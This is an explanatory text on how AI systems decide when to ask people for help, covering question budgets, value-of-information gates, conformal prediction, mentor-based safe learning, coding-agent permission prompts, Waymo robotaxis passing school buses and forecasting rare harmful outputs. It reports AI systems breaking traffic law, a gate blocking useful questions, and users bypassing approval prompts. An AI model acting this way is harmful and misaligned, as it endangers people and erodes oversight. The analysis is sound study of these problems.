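A well-timed question can supply a label that nobody collected in advance, but people soon tire of questions, so an assistant has to decide which ones are worth the interruption. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited customer-service assistants to one, two or three questions per task. The limits saved users a lot of effort, but the one-question limit also eliminated about half of what the assistants gained by asking.

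### A budget of one, two or three questions

The assistants were eight language models. Each attempted each of 382 test tasks three times. The tasks covered online shopping and customer service for retail, airlines and telecom. Another language model played the user, who opened with a vague request and gave details only when asked. In one shopping task, the user asks for "milks & creams" and mentions a dietary requirement, a package size or a price limit only if the assistant raises it. The reward was each benchmark's official score for the finished task, from 0 to 100.

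With no limit on questions, the assistants asked an average of 2.8 per task. The limit did not apply to exchanges that the company's rules required, such as identity checks.

A plain count doesn't distinguish useful questions from pointless ones, so Zhang and colleagues also defined an attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for not being worth asking. A language model rated both qualities. A question rated 16 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value scores 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. To check the measure, two annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75 per cent of the time.

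The table compares each budget with unlimited asking, which earned an average reward of 49.4.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward points lost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much reward is lost under a question budget, because assistants that asked nothing already earned about 35 points. Allowing one question added about 7 points, a second added 3.1 and a third 1.2. Questions beyond the third earned only 1.8 points per unit of the user's attention. A limit therefore benefits a user who would give up two points of reward to save one unit of attention, but not a user who cares more about the result.

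Telling the assistants to ask sparingly worked much less well than giving them a three-question budget. The instruction reduced the attention required by 16 per cent and lost 2.4 points, while the budget reduced it by more than twice as much and lost 2.8 points.

The right budget also depends on the model. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per task and scored 5.5 points more than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points more. When Zhang and colleagues valued a unit of attention at three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

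These reductions are probably somewhat smaller for users. They shrink to 37.7, 26.5 and 17.3 per cent if the required exchanges are counted too. The budget also limits messages rather than questions, and a typical message contained about two questions. The users were simulated. In a separate test on research questions, where the user revealed one clue at a time, budgets of one to eight questions gave a reduction of only 15.6 per cent, and performance fell by 3.1 points.

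### What an answer is worth

A fixed limit on the number of questions does not help an assistant choose which ones to ask. In theory, it should ask whenever the loss that the answer is expected to prevent outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. The assistant puts the probability that they want a size 9 at 90 per cent and a size 10 at 10 per cent. The wrong size would cost the customer £10 in postage and trouble, and answering a question costs them 50p worth of time. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is size 9, with an expected loss of 0.1 × £10 = £1. If it asks, it will send the right size and the loss is zero. The answer is worth £1, so the assistant should ask. In general,

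value of information = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after the answer.

At these prices, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 per cent. If a mistake cost £500, it should ask even at 0.1 per cent. Asking is useless when the answer could not change what the assistant does, however uncertain it is about the answer. For example, one assistant in the study asked a customer to confirm which order they meant when the customer had only one order.

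The calculation goes wrong if the assistant's probability is wrong. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent confident that a customer wants a size 9, but only 90 per cent of similar customers do. It then values the answer at 0.01 × £10 = 10p and does not ask. Over 1,000 exchanges it sends 100 wrong pairs, which cost the customers £1,000. Asking every time would have cost them £500. Because the assistant doesn't ask, it gets none of the answers that would have lowered its confidence, so unless someone reports the wrong pairs, the next 1,000 exchanges will go the same way.

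Something similar happened in the online shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the assistant that reviewed each question before sending it, using a record of the user's earlier answers. Across all four kinds of task, the review cut the demand on users' attention by a further 13 per cent with little loss of reward, and it removed 20 per cent of the least valuable questions but only 5 per cent of the most valuable. In the shopping tasks, however, it treated options on a product page as if they were the shopper's preferences. For example, it blocked a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes, even though the list did not show which one the shopper wears. As a result, 27 per cent of sessions contained no questions, compared with 11 per cent under the same budgets without the review.

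The researchers then changed the rule so that the review could block a question only if it cited an earlier answer, named a tool that would return the answer, or explained why no answer would change what the assistant did. In a test with three models, the share of sessions without a question fell from 23 to 7 per cent, and the reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. They applied the new rule only to shopping because it had seemed to make the retail assistant worse during development.

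### A gate that let most questions through

Zhang and colleagues also tested a value-of-information gate, adapted from earlier work. The assistant listed up to five interpretations of what the user wanted and gave each a probability. It then proposed up to four questions, predicted the replies and calculated how the probabilities would change. It asked the best question if it expected the answer to raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than 0.27.

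With the gate, the demand on people's attention was about 4 per cent higher than without it, and the reward was 2 points lower. In a sample of 3,445 reviews, 82 per cent of the estimated gains were above the threshold, so the gate seldom stopped a question. Among the questions it approved, the estimated value did not correlate with the value the judge assigned. Here the faulty estimates led to too many questions instead of too few.

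The threshold in this version also did not depend on the cost of a mistake. In the shoe example, the answer would raise the leading probability from 0.9 to 1. This gain of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.27, so the gate would block the question whether the mistake cost £10 or £10,000.

A higher threshold and stricter enforcement reduced the number of questions, but for the same amount of a person's attention, the assistants earned 3 to 4 points less than with a budget alone. When the researchers combined the gate with a budget, the assistants asked as often as with the budget alone, but their questions were less valuable and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same amount of attention. These follow-ups show that a language model's own estimates of the value of information can be too poor to use. They don't show that the principle itself is bad, because they used three models from one company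 and the researchers' own version of the gate.

### Paying to see a reward

The idea of penalizing software for getting feedback is older than these assistants. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied software that receives a fixed penalty each time it observes a reward, like the plant-watering robot that lost 0.2 for switching on its monitor.

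*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. Whether to pay for another evaluation depends on how much a better choice would be worth to later patients.

An assistant that decides whether to ask by calculating the value of one more evaluation stops asking too early. Suppose treatment A has worked for seven patients out of ten and treatment B for five out of ten. One more success would bring B to six out of 11, and one more failure would bring A to seven out of 11, so A would still have the better record in either case. Because no single result can change the choice, the calculation gives the next evaluation a value of zero. Yet B may well be the better treatment, and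 fifty more results could easily reverse the ranking.

Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that looks further ahead. The software estimates how many evaluations it would take to change which treatment it ranks as better, and multiplies that number by the price of each evaluation. It keeps paying while this total is less than the expected loss from choosing now, multiplied by a constant that the designer sets. With a constant of 1, if 50 evaluations would cost £250,000 and the expected loss from a premature choice is £1 million, the trial should continue. Once the software stops paying, it should not start again, because without a new observation its estimates stay the same and there is less time left to use an answer.

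Software that assumes anything untested is good never gives up reward to get feedback, as in the corridor with two coins. Thompson sampling, another common way to explore, fails for the same reason. It draws one plausible set of rewards at random and plans as if that set were true, so it never plans to give up reward to find out what a reward is.

Schulze and Evans found that even a method designed to weigh the value of learning could stop asking questions. It simulated many possible futures and asked only if asking led to higher rewards in them. But the part that chose actions in the later stages of each simulation had learned only from real answers, not simulated ones, so simulated questions appeared useless. The method therefore asked too few real questions, which left that part with little to learn from. Schulze and Evans called this a vicious circle, and reduced the problem by letting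 that part learn from the answers within each simulation.

A similar idea can save labels in training. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, trained a language model on comparisons between answers and requested a human preference only when the model was uncertain which answer people would prefer. Otherwise, it trained on its own prediction. With about half as many human labels, the model scored 0.35 per cent higher on a set of standard tests than one trained with all the labels. But when the model is confident and wrong, this method skips the question and also trains the model on its wrong prediction.

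### Asking often enough to meet a target

A system with poorly calibrated confidence can still ask at the right rate if engineers first check that confidence against a sample of known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this in KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence between 0 and 1.

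Engineers then collect scenarios in which they know the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. For each scenario, they recorded the model's confidence in the right option. For a target success rate of 85 per cent in new scenarios, the threshold is the 341st highest of the 400 values, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.

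Suppose that value is 0.2. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9 and the metal bowl 0.05, only the plastic bowl is left and the robot carries out that option. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.3, it keeps both and asks the person to choose.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, the confidence of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. In those cases the right option is among those the robot keeps, so either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. This technique is called conformal prediction. (Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target would hold with 99 per cent probability for the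 particular 400 scenarios they had drawn.)

The argument does not require the confidence values to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options in a list regardless of what they were, the method still met its 85 per cent target. But it asked for help in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent with the original model. A worse model leads to more questions instead of more failures, the reverse of what happened with the overconfident shoe assistant.

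The drawback is that the robots ask many questions. In a kitchen, a real robot given many deliberately ambiguous instructions chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time with help and 62 per cent without. It asked for help in two trials out of three. A robot arm that had to sort three food items by a person's partly hidden preferences got the plan right in 76 per cent of trials, but it needed help at some point in 92 per cent. A simpler way of choosing when to ask reached the same success rates but needed help more often in both experiments.

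The guarantee fails if the 400 scenarios don't represent those the robot will meet. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a hospital, even if its language model is just as confident there. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot's plan was right in 87 per cent of trials, but it completed the task in 76 per cent. Finally, the guarantee holds only if the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and the person gives the right answer when asked. If the camera software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may not ask for help.

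Even when all these assumptions hold, the target is an average over all scenarios. If metal bowls appear in 5 per cent of them, the robot could put every one in the microwave without asking and still succeed 85 per cent of the time. Engineers could set a stricter target, but that takes more labels. With 400 values, a 99.9 per cent target would put the threshold at the 401st, which does not exist, so the robot would have to ask every time. A threshold at that level requires at least 999 scenarios.

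### A mentor who prevents fatal mistakes

An 85 per cent success rate is useless when a single failure would be catastrophic. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether a system can learn to avoid such failures while relying less and less on a person.

In one model of this problem, the system faces a long series of situations. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and the system never learns what that chance was. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. The goal is to bring this product as close as possible to the mentor's, while the share of steps on which the system asks falls towards zero as the series gets longer.

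In general, a system that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot be nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a world in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the next. The mentor always chooses the safe action. Suppose the system takes a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the dangerous action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. If the system asks once in each of 1,000 sections and guesses in the other 9,000, it will choose the dangerous action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

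The positive result adds an assumption that rules out such worlds. The mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples when no mistake is fatal. The set must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both are standard measures of how hard a set is to learn. A second assumption, which the impossible world also satisfies, is *local generalisation*. An action the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe in any similar situation as the mentor's choice there. The added chance of a catastrophe is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most 0.002 to the chance of a catastrophe.

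The algorithm mostly follows whichever policy has agreed best with the mentor so far. Before it acts, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action it plans to take. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, even familiar ones. The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each one from being very dangerous. In the mathematical bound, the random questions make up most of the total over a long series. They also protect against an overconfident system failing to ask, because they don't depend on its estimate of its own uncertainty.

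The rate at which the system can reduce its questions depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T steps, the share of steps on which it asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), and the gap between the mentor's chance of safety and the system's shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a system with one feature would ask on 10 per cent of a million steps, and the gap would be 1 per cent. With ten features, it would ask on 72 per cent of those steps, the gap would be 52 per cent, and it would need 10^42 steps to bring the questions down to 10 per cent. The theorem shows that safe learning with fewer and fewer questions is possible in principle, but it does not indicate how many questions a real robot would need.

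A system can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to systems that have to earn rewards where some actions can't be undone. They proved that the system's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate of questions falls towards zero. The comparison follows the mentor and the system along separate paths from the same start, so a system that drives into a ditch in the first minute can't count as successful just because it does as well as the mentor would from inside the ditch.

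Local generalisation is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared spots by size alone would treat the larger one as familiar and not ask about it. A better description would put the two far apart, but someone has to provide it or the system has to learn it. The plant-watering robot had this problem with cacti, which its reward model treated much like ordinary plants.

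The other limits concern the mentor. The theorem guarantees only that the system will be nearly as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is careless. The mentor must also give a considered answer every time. That answer must arrive before the system acts, which is hard to arrange for a moving car, as the next case, on remote assistance, shows.

### How often people approve and interrupt

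Data on coding agents, which write and run software for a user, suggest that people do not always think before they answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act. Most of these actions are probably safe and routine, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic suggests that the reviews can become a habit.

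Value of information gives a rough idea of whether such prompts are worthwhile. If each takes ten seconds, 100 prompts take about 17 minutes and produce three refusals, or one for every five or six minutes of attention. If a refusal usually saves a minute of tidying up, the prompts take more time than they save. But preventing one deletion that would take an eight-hour day to repair saves as much time as 2,880 prompts take, provided the user notices it among the routine requests. The approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users let through. KnowNo's questions may be harder to answer out of habit, because they ask the person to choose between options instead of approving one.

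Many users stop answering individual prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, as The Decoder reports. The share was above 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. The study notes that the default settings required approval for each action, so part of the rise may come from users who changed the settings to suit a preference they already had. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

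The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced some of the agent's questions with their own judgement about when to step in. An interruption can catch an error that the agent is too confident to ask about, but only if the user is watching at the time.

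## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The taxis belonged to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Nobody disputes that drivers in Texas must stop and wait for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and violations are easy to judge from video. Waymo changed its software and recalled the old version, but violations continued, and a year later the US road-safety regulator was still investigating why.

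### Nineteen violations in three months

The first incident to draw attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

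Robotaxis had also passed stopped school buses several times in Austin, where every school bus has a camera that films cars passing its stop arm. Bus drivers had not reported any of these incidents. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district found the pattern only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its footage.

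Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a 20 November letter to Waymo, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them from 19 August to 14 November. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Waymo said its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. Both accounts could be true if the student had already left the car's lane, but another child might have followed.

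The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### The fault that Waymo recalled

Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars' software included features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features caused no known problem of this kind until a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

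Waymo traced the first such event to 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in how often its cars passed buses and found the fault. The company decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The recall formally documented this update, which every affected car already had. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

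This explanation is plausible for many of the violations, but it can't explain all of them. The first in Austin happened on 19 August, the day before the faulty release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are also missing from Waymo's 12 citations, although some may not have led to one.

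### Violations after the fix

In a letter of 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, and the district concluded that the updates weren't working. But the last of the five was on 14 November, and cars were still receiving the fix until 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

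That can't explain the later violations. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By late January 2026, the district's total was 23 or 24 violations, depending on the report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

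On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not found that the fix failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

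Without that total, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether violations became less frequent. Suppose there were 20 in the 13 weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most would have happened after the fix, but the rate would have fallen by about half, from 1.5 a week to 0.7. Such figures would support Waymo's claim of a "material improvement" since the update, though the problem would still be far from solved.

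Waymo adds that it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, that is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. (How much a run without failures can prove is a matter for the next case.)

### Seven buses in a parking lot

The district also helped Waymo collect more examples of its buses. Its transport director, Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that he offered Waymo school buses and a parking lot in early December (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and "another two or three violations" followed, according to a copy of the article in testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

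Waymo has confirmed the session in general terms. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, quote the company's description of it as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". That suggests Waymo wanted to know how well its cars recognised the signals on different buses. It doesn't establish that the cars had too few examples before, or that Waymo trained on the recordings, which it may have wanted only for testing.

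The violations that followed are therefore weak evidence against collecting more examples. Waymo has not announced when, or whether, software that drew on the recordings reached its cars. The session may also have improved coverage in only some respects. Recordings of seven buses in a parking lot can include several arrangements of lights, but they can't reproduce a four-lane road where other drivers are ignoring the stop arm. The next well-documented violation happened in that situation.

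### A one-word answer from Michigan

A driverless car can ask a person for help through *remote assistance*, which means information or advice from someone in another place. The person doesn't drive. In the system Waymo uses, the software handles all the driving within a defined area and must be able to stop safely by itself. It sends a question when it needs help with a situation, and then acts on the reply. Assistants can do other things too. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. (No school bus appears to have been involved.)

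NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the Austin incident, which took place on 12 January 2026 at about 7:55 a.m. in clear weather. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

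The car had stopped correctly and asked a relevant question, but it broke the law just after receiving a wrong answer. KnowNo, the method for robots that ask for help described in the previous case, guarantees its success rate only if the person answers correctly. The answer "No" was also ambiguous, because it could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions, or a request to point out the stop arm, might have exposed the mistake.

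A car can also be designed to give a single answer less weight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software was 90 per cent sure the signals were on, and that assistants give the wrong answer to such questions 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16.

If waiting takes a minute and driving on could kill a child, a chance of about one in six that the first assistant's "No" is wrong is a good reason to wait. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce that chance to 0.4 per cent, but only if the two made mistakes independently. If both were watching the same unclear video, they might well make the same mistake, just as reward models trained on the same labels share errors.

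The preliminary report doesn't cover how certain the car was, what the assistant could see or how long the assistant took to answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance before this incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025). The agency asked what part assistants played around school buses and what criteria they or the software used to decide that a car could proceed.

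### Causes on the record

The published explanations point to different parts of the system, and some violations have no explanation yet.

| Violations | Published explanation | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Waymo: the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign | Perception |
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo: after a change in prediction, cars moved off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Prediction and planning |
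| Austin, 12 January 2026 | NTSB: an assistant answered "No" while the signals were on | Human error, at least in part |
| Those before the release of 20 August 2025 | None | Unknown |
| Others after 17 November 2025 | None | Unknown |

The explanations for Atlanta and for the 12 citations are both Waymo's own. The Atlanta explanation comes from *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025). The NTSB has established the sequence of events on 12 January but not yet the probable cause. It has not explained why, in daylight, the car needed human help with a bus that had flashing lights and two stop arms. The software may have failed to recognise the signals, or Waymo may have designed it to check with a person before passing any bus.

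None of these documents lists a shortage of examples as a cause. The recalled fault looks like a different problem, because the cars stopped and then followed a second rule that conflicted with the first. More labelled pictures of school buses would not have removed that conflict, although more test drives around buses might have revealed it before the release. In this respect, the case is more like that of the robot rewarded for using bleach than that of the robot that threw away a phone.

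The session in the parking lot and the car's question on 12 January fit a shortage of examples better, but they show only that this explanation is possible. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses, and how many times each car has encountered one. With those answers, investigators could check whether violations were concentrated among unfamiliar kinds of bus or unusual views. If cars passed common and rare buses at the same rate, a shortage of examples would be an unlikely explanation.

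The case shows how feedback can arrive too slowly to be useful. Cameras recorded violations from the first week of school, but the district didn't notice the pattern until after the Atlanta incident, and Waymo's engineers identified the fault only in October. The delay came from who was looking at the recordings, since a person could have judged each video in seconds.

### Fewer pedestrian injuries on average

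Waymo's main defence is its general safety record. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who claims that its cars have a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. The comparison is presumably per mile driven. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he adds that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents under investigation involved a collision, and that Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers.

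Even if the figure for pedestrian injuries is correct, it is almost useless for judging safety around school buses. The violations don't affect it because none of them injured anyone, and even a real danger would hardly change it. If each illegal pass had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, 1.5 passes a week would lead to about one injury in 670 school weeks, or more than 18 years. The fleet would drive nearly two billion miles in that time at its 2025 rate. Similarly, the robot arm's reward model had good overall accuracy, but that measure gave little weight to the failures that mattered.

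A fairer measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same roads. Peña notes that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 of these violations a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.5 per cent of that number. That rate would be worse than human drivers' if Waymo's cars made up less than about 0.5 per cent of the traffic that meets Austin's stopped buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. That would be right if the cars' share was about 0.05 per cent, but neither he nor Waymo has published the count of encounters needed to check it.

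Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software defect can also affect a whole fleet. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, so any of them could make the same mistake in the same situation. The shared software also let Waymo update the whole fleet in 12 days, which no regulator could do with human drivers.

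## Estimating rare failures from a small checked sample

If someone checks 300 random runs of a system and finds no failures, up to 1 per cent of its runs could still fail. In a million runs, that would be 10,000 failures. The figure comes from the *rule of three*, which medical researchers use for side effects that did not appear in a trial. When n random checks find no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

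If a fraction p of runs fail, the chance that n random checks find no failures is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 checks, this chance is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. Higher failure rates make a clean result even less likely, so 300 clean checks rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. In general, n clean checks give an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million checks with no failures.

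*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects as well as how many patients it had. If a checker recognises only half of the failures, 300 clean checks give a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1. The same adjustment applies to Waymo's report of no school-bus citations since March 2026. If that period included 20 school weeks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 citations a week. If only half of the violations lead to a citation, there could be as many as 0.3 violations a week, which would still be a large improvement on the 1.5 a week in Austin in autumn 2025.

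*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 checked runs involved children, the bound for runs with children is 10 per cent. The review adds that regulators want companies to use the rule for some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and that doing so can make those effects look more common than they are. The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower.

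### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A yes-or-no check doesn't show how close a run came to failing. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that got a safe answer once may later get a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a prompt produces a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They used the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger set of prompts.

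Suppose a developer measures this probability for 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−8, and the riskiest of the 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. So the exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10^−2, and the riskiest of 100,000 will produce the bad behaviour about one time in ten. If the developer had instead read one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no bad behaviour.

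To find such a pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the forecast:

highest score among n prompts ≈ a + b log n.

In the example, each tenfold increase in n adds 0.69 to the score, so b is 0.30. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three distributions, and the line is correct for the one called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues support that choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

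The forecast also gives the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each prompt once. This can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 86 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. They made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against results from larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results instead of only the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

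| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. For the riskiest prompt, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very inaccurate. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a system look safer than it is. The method's forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal curve.

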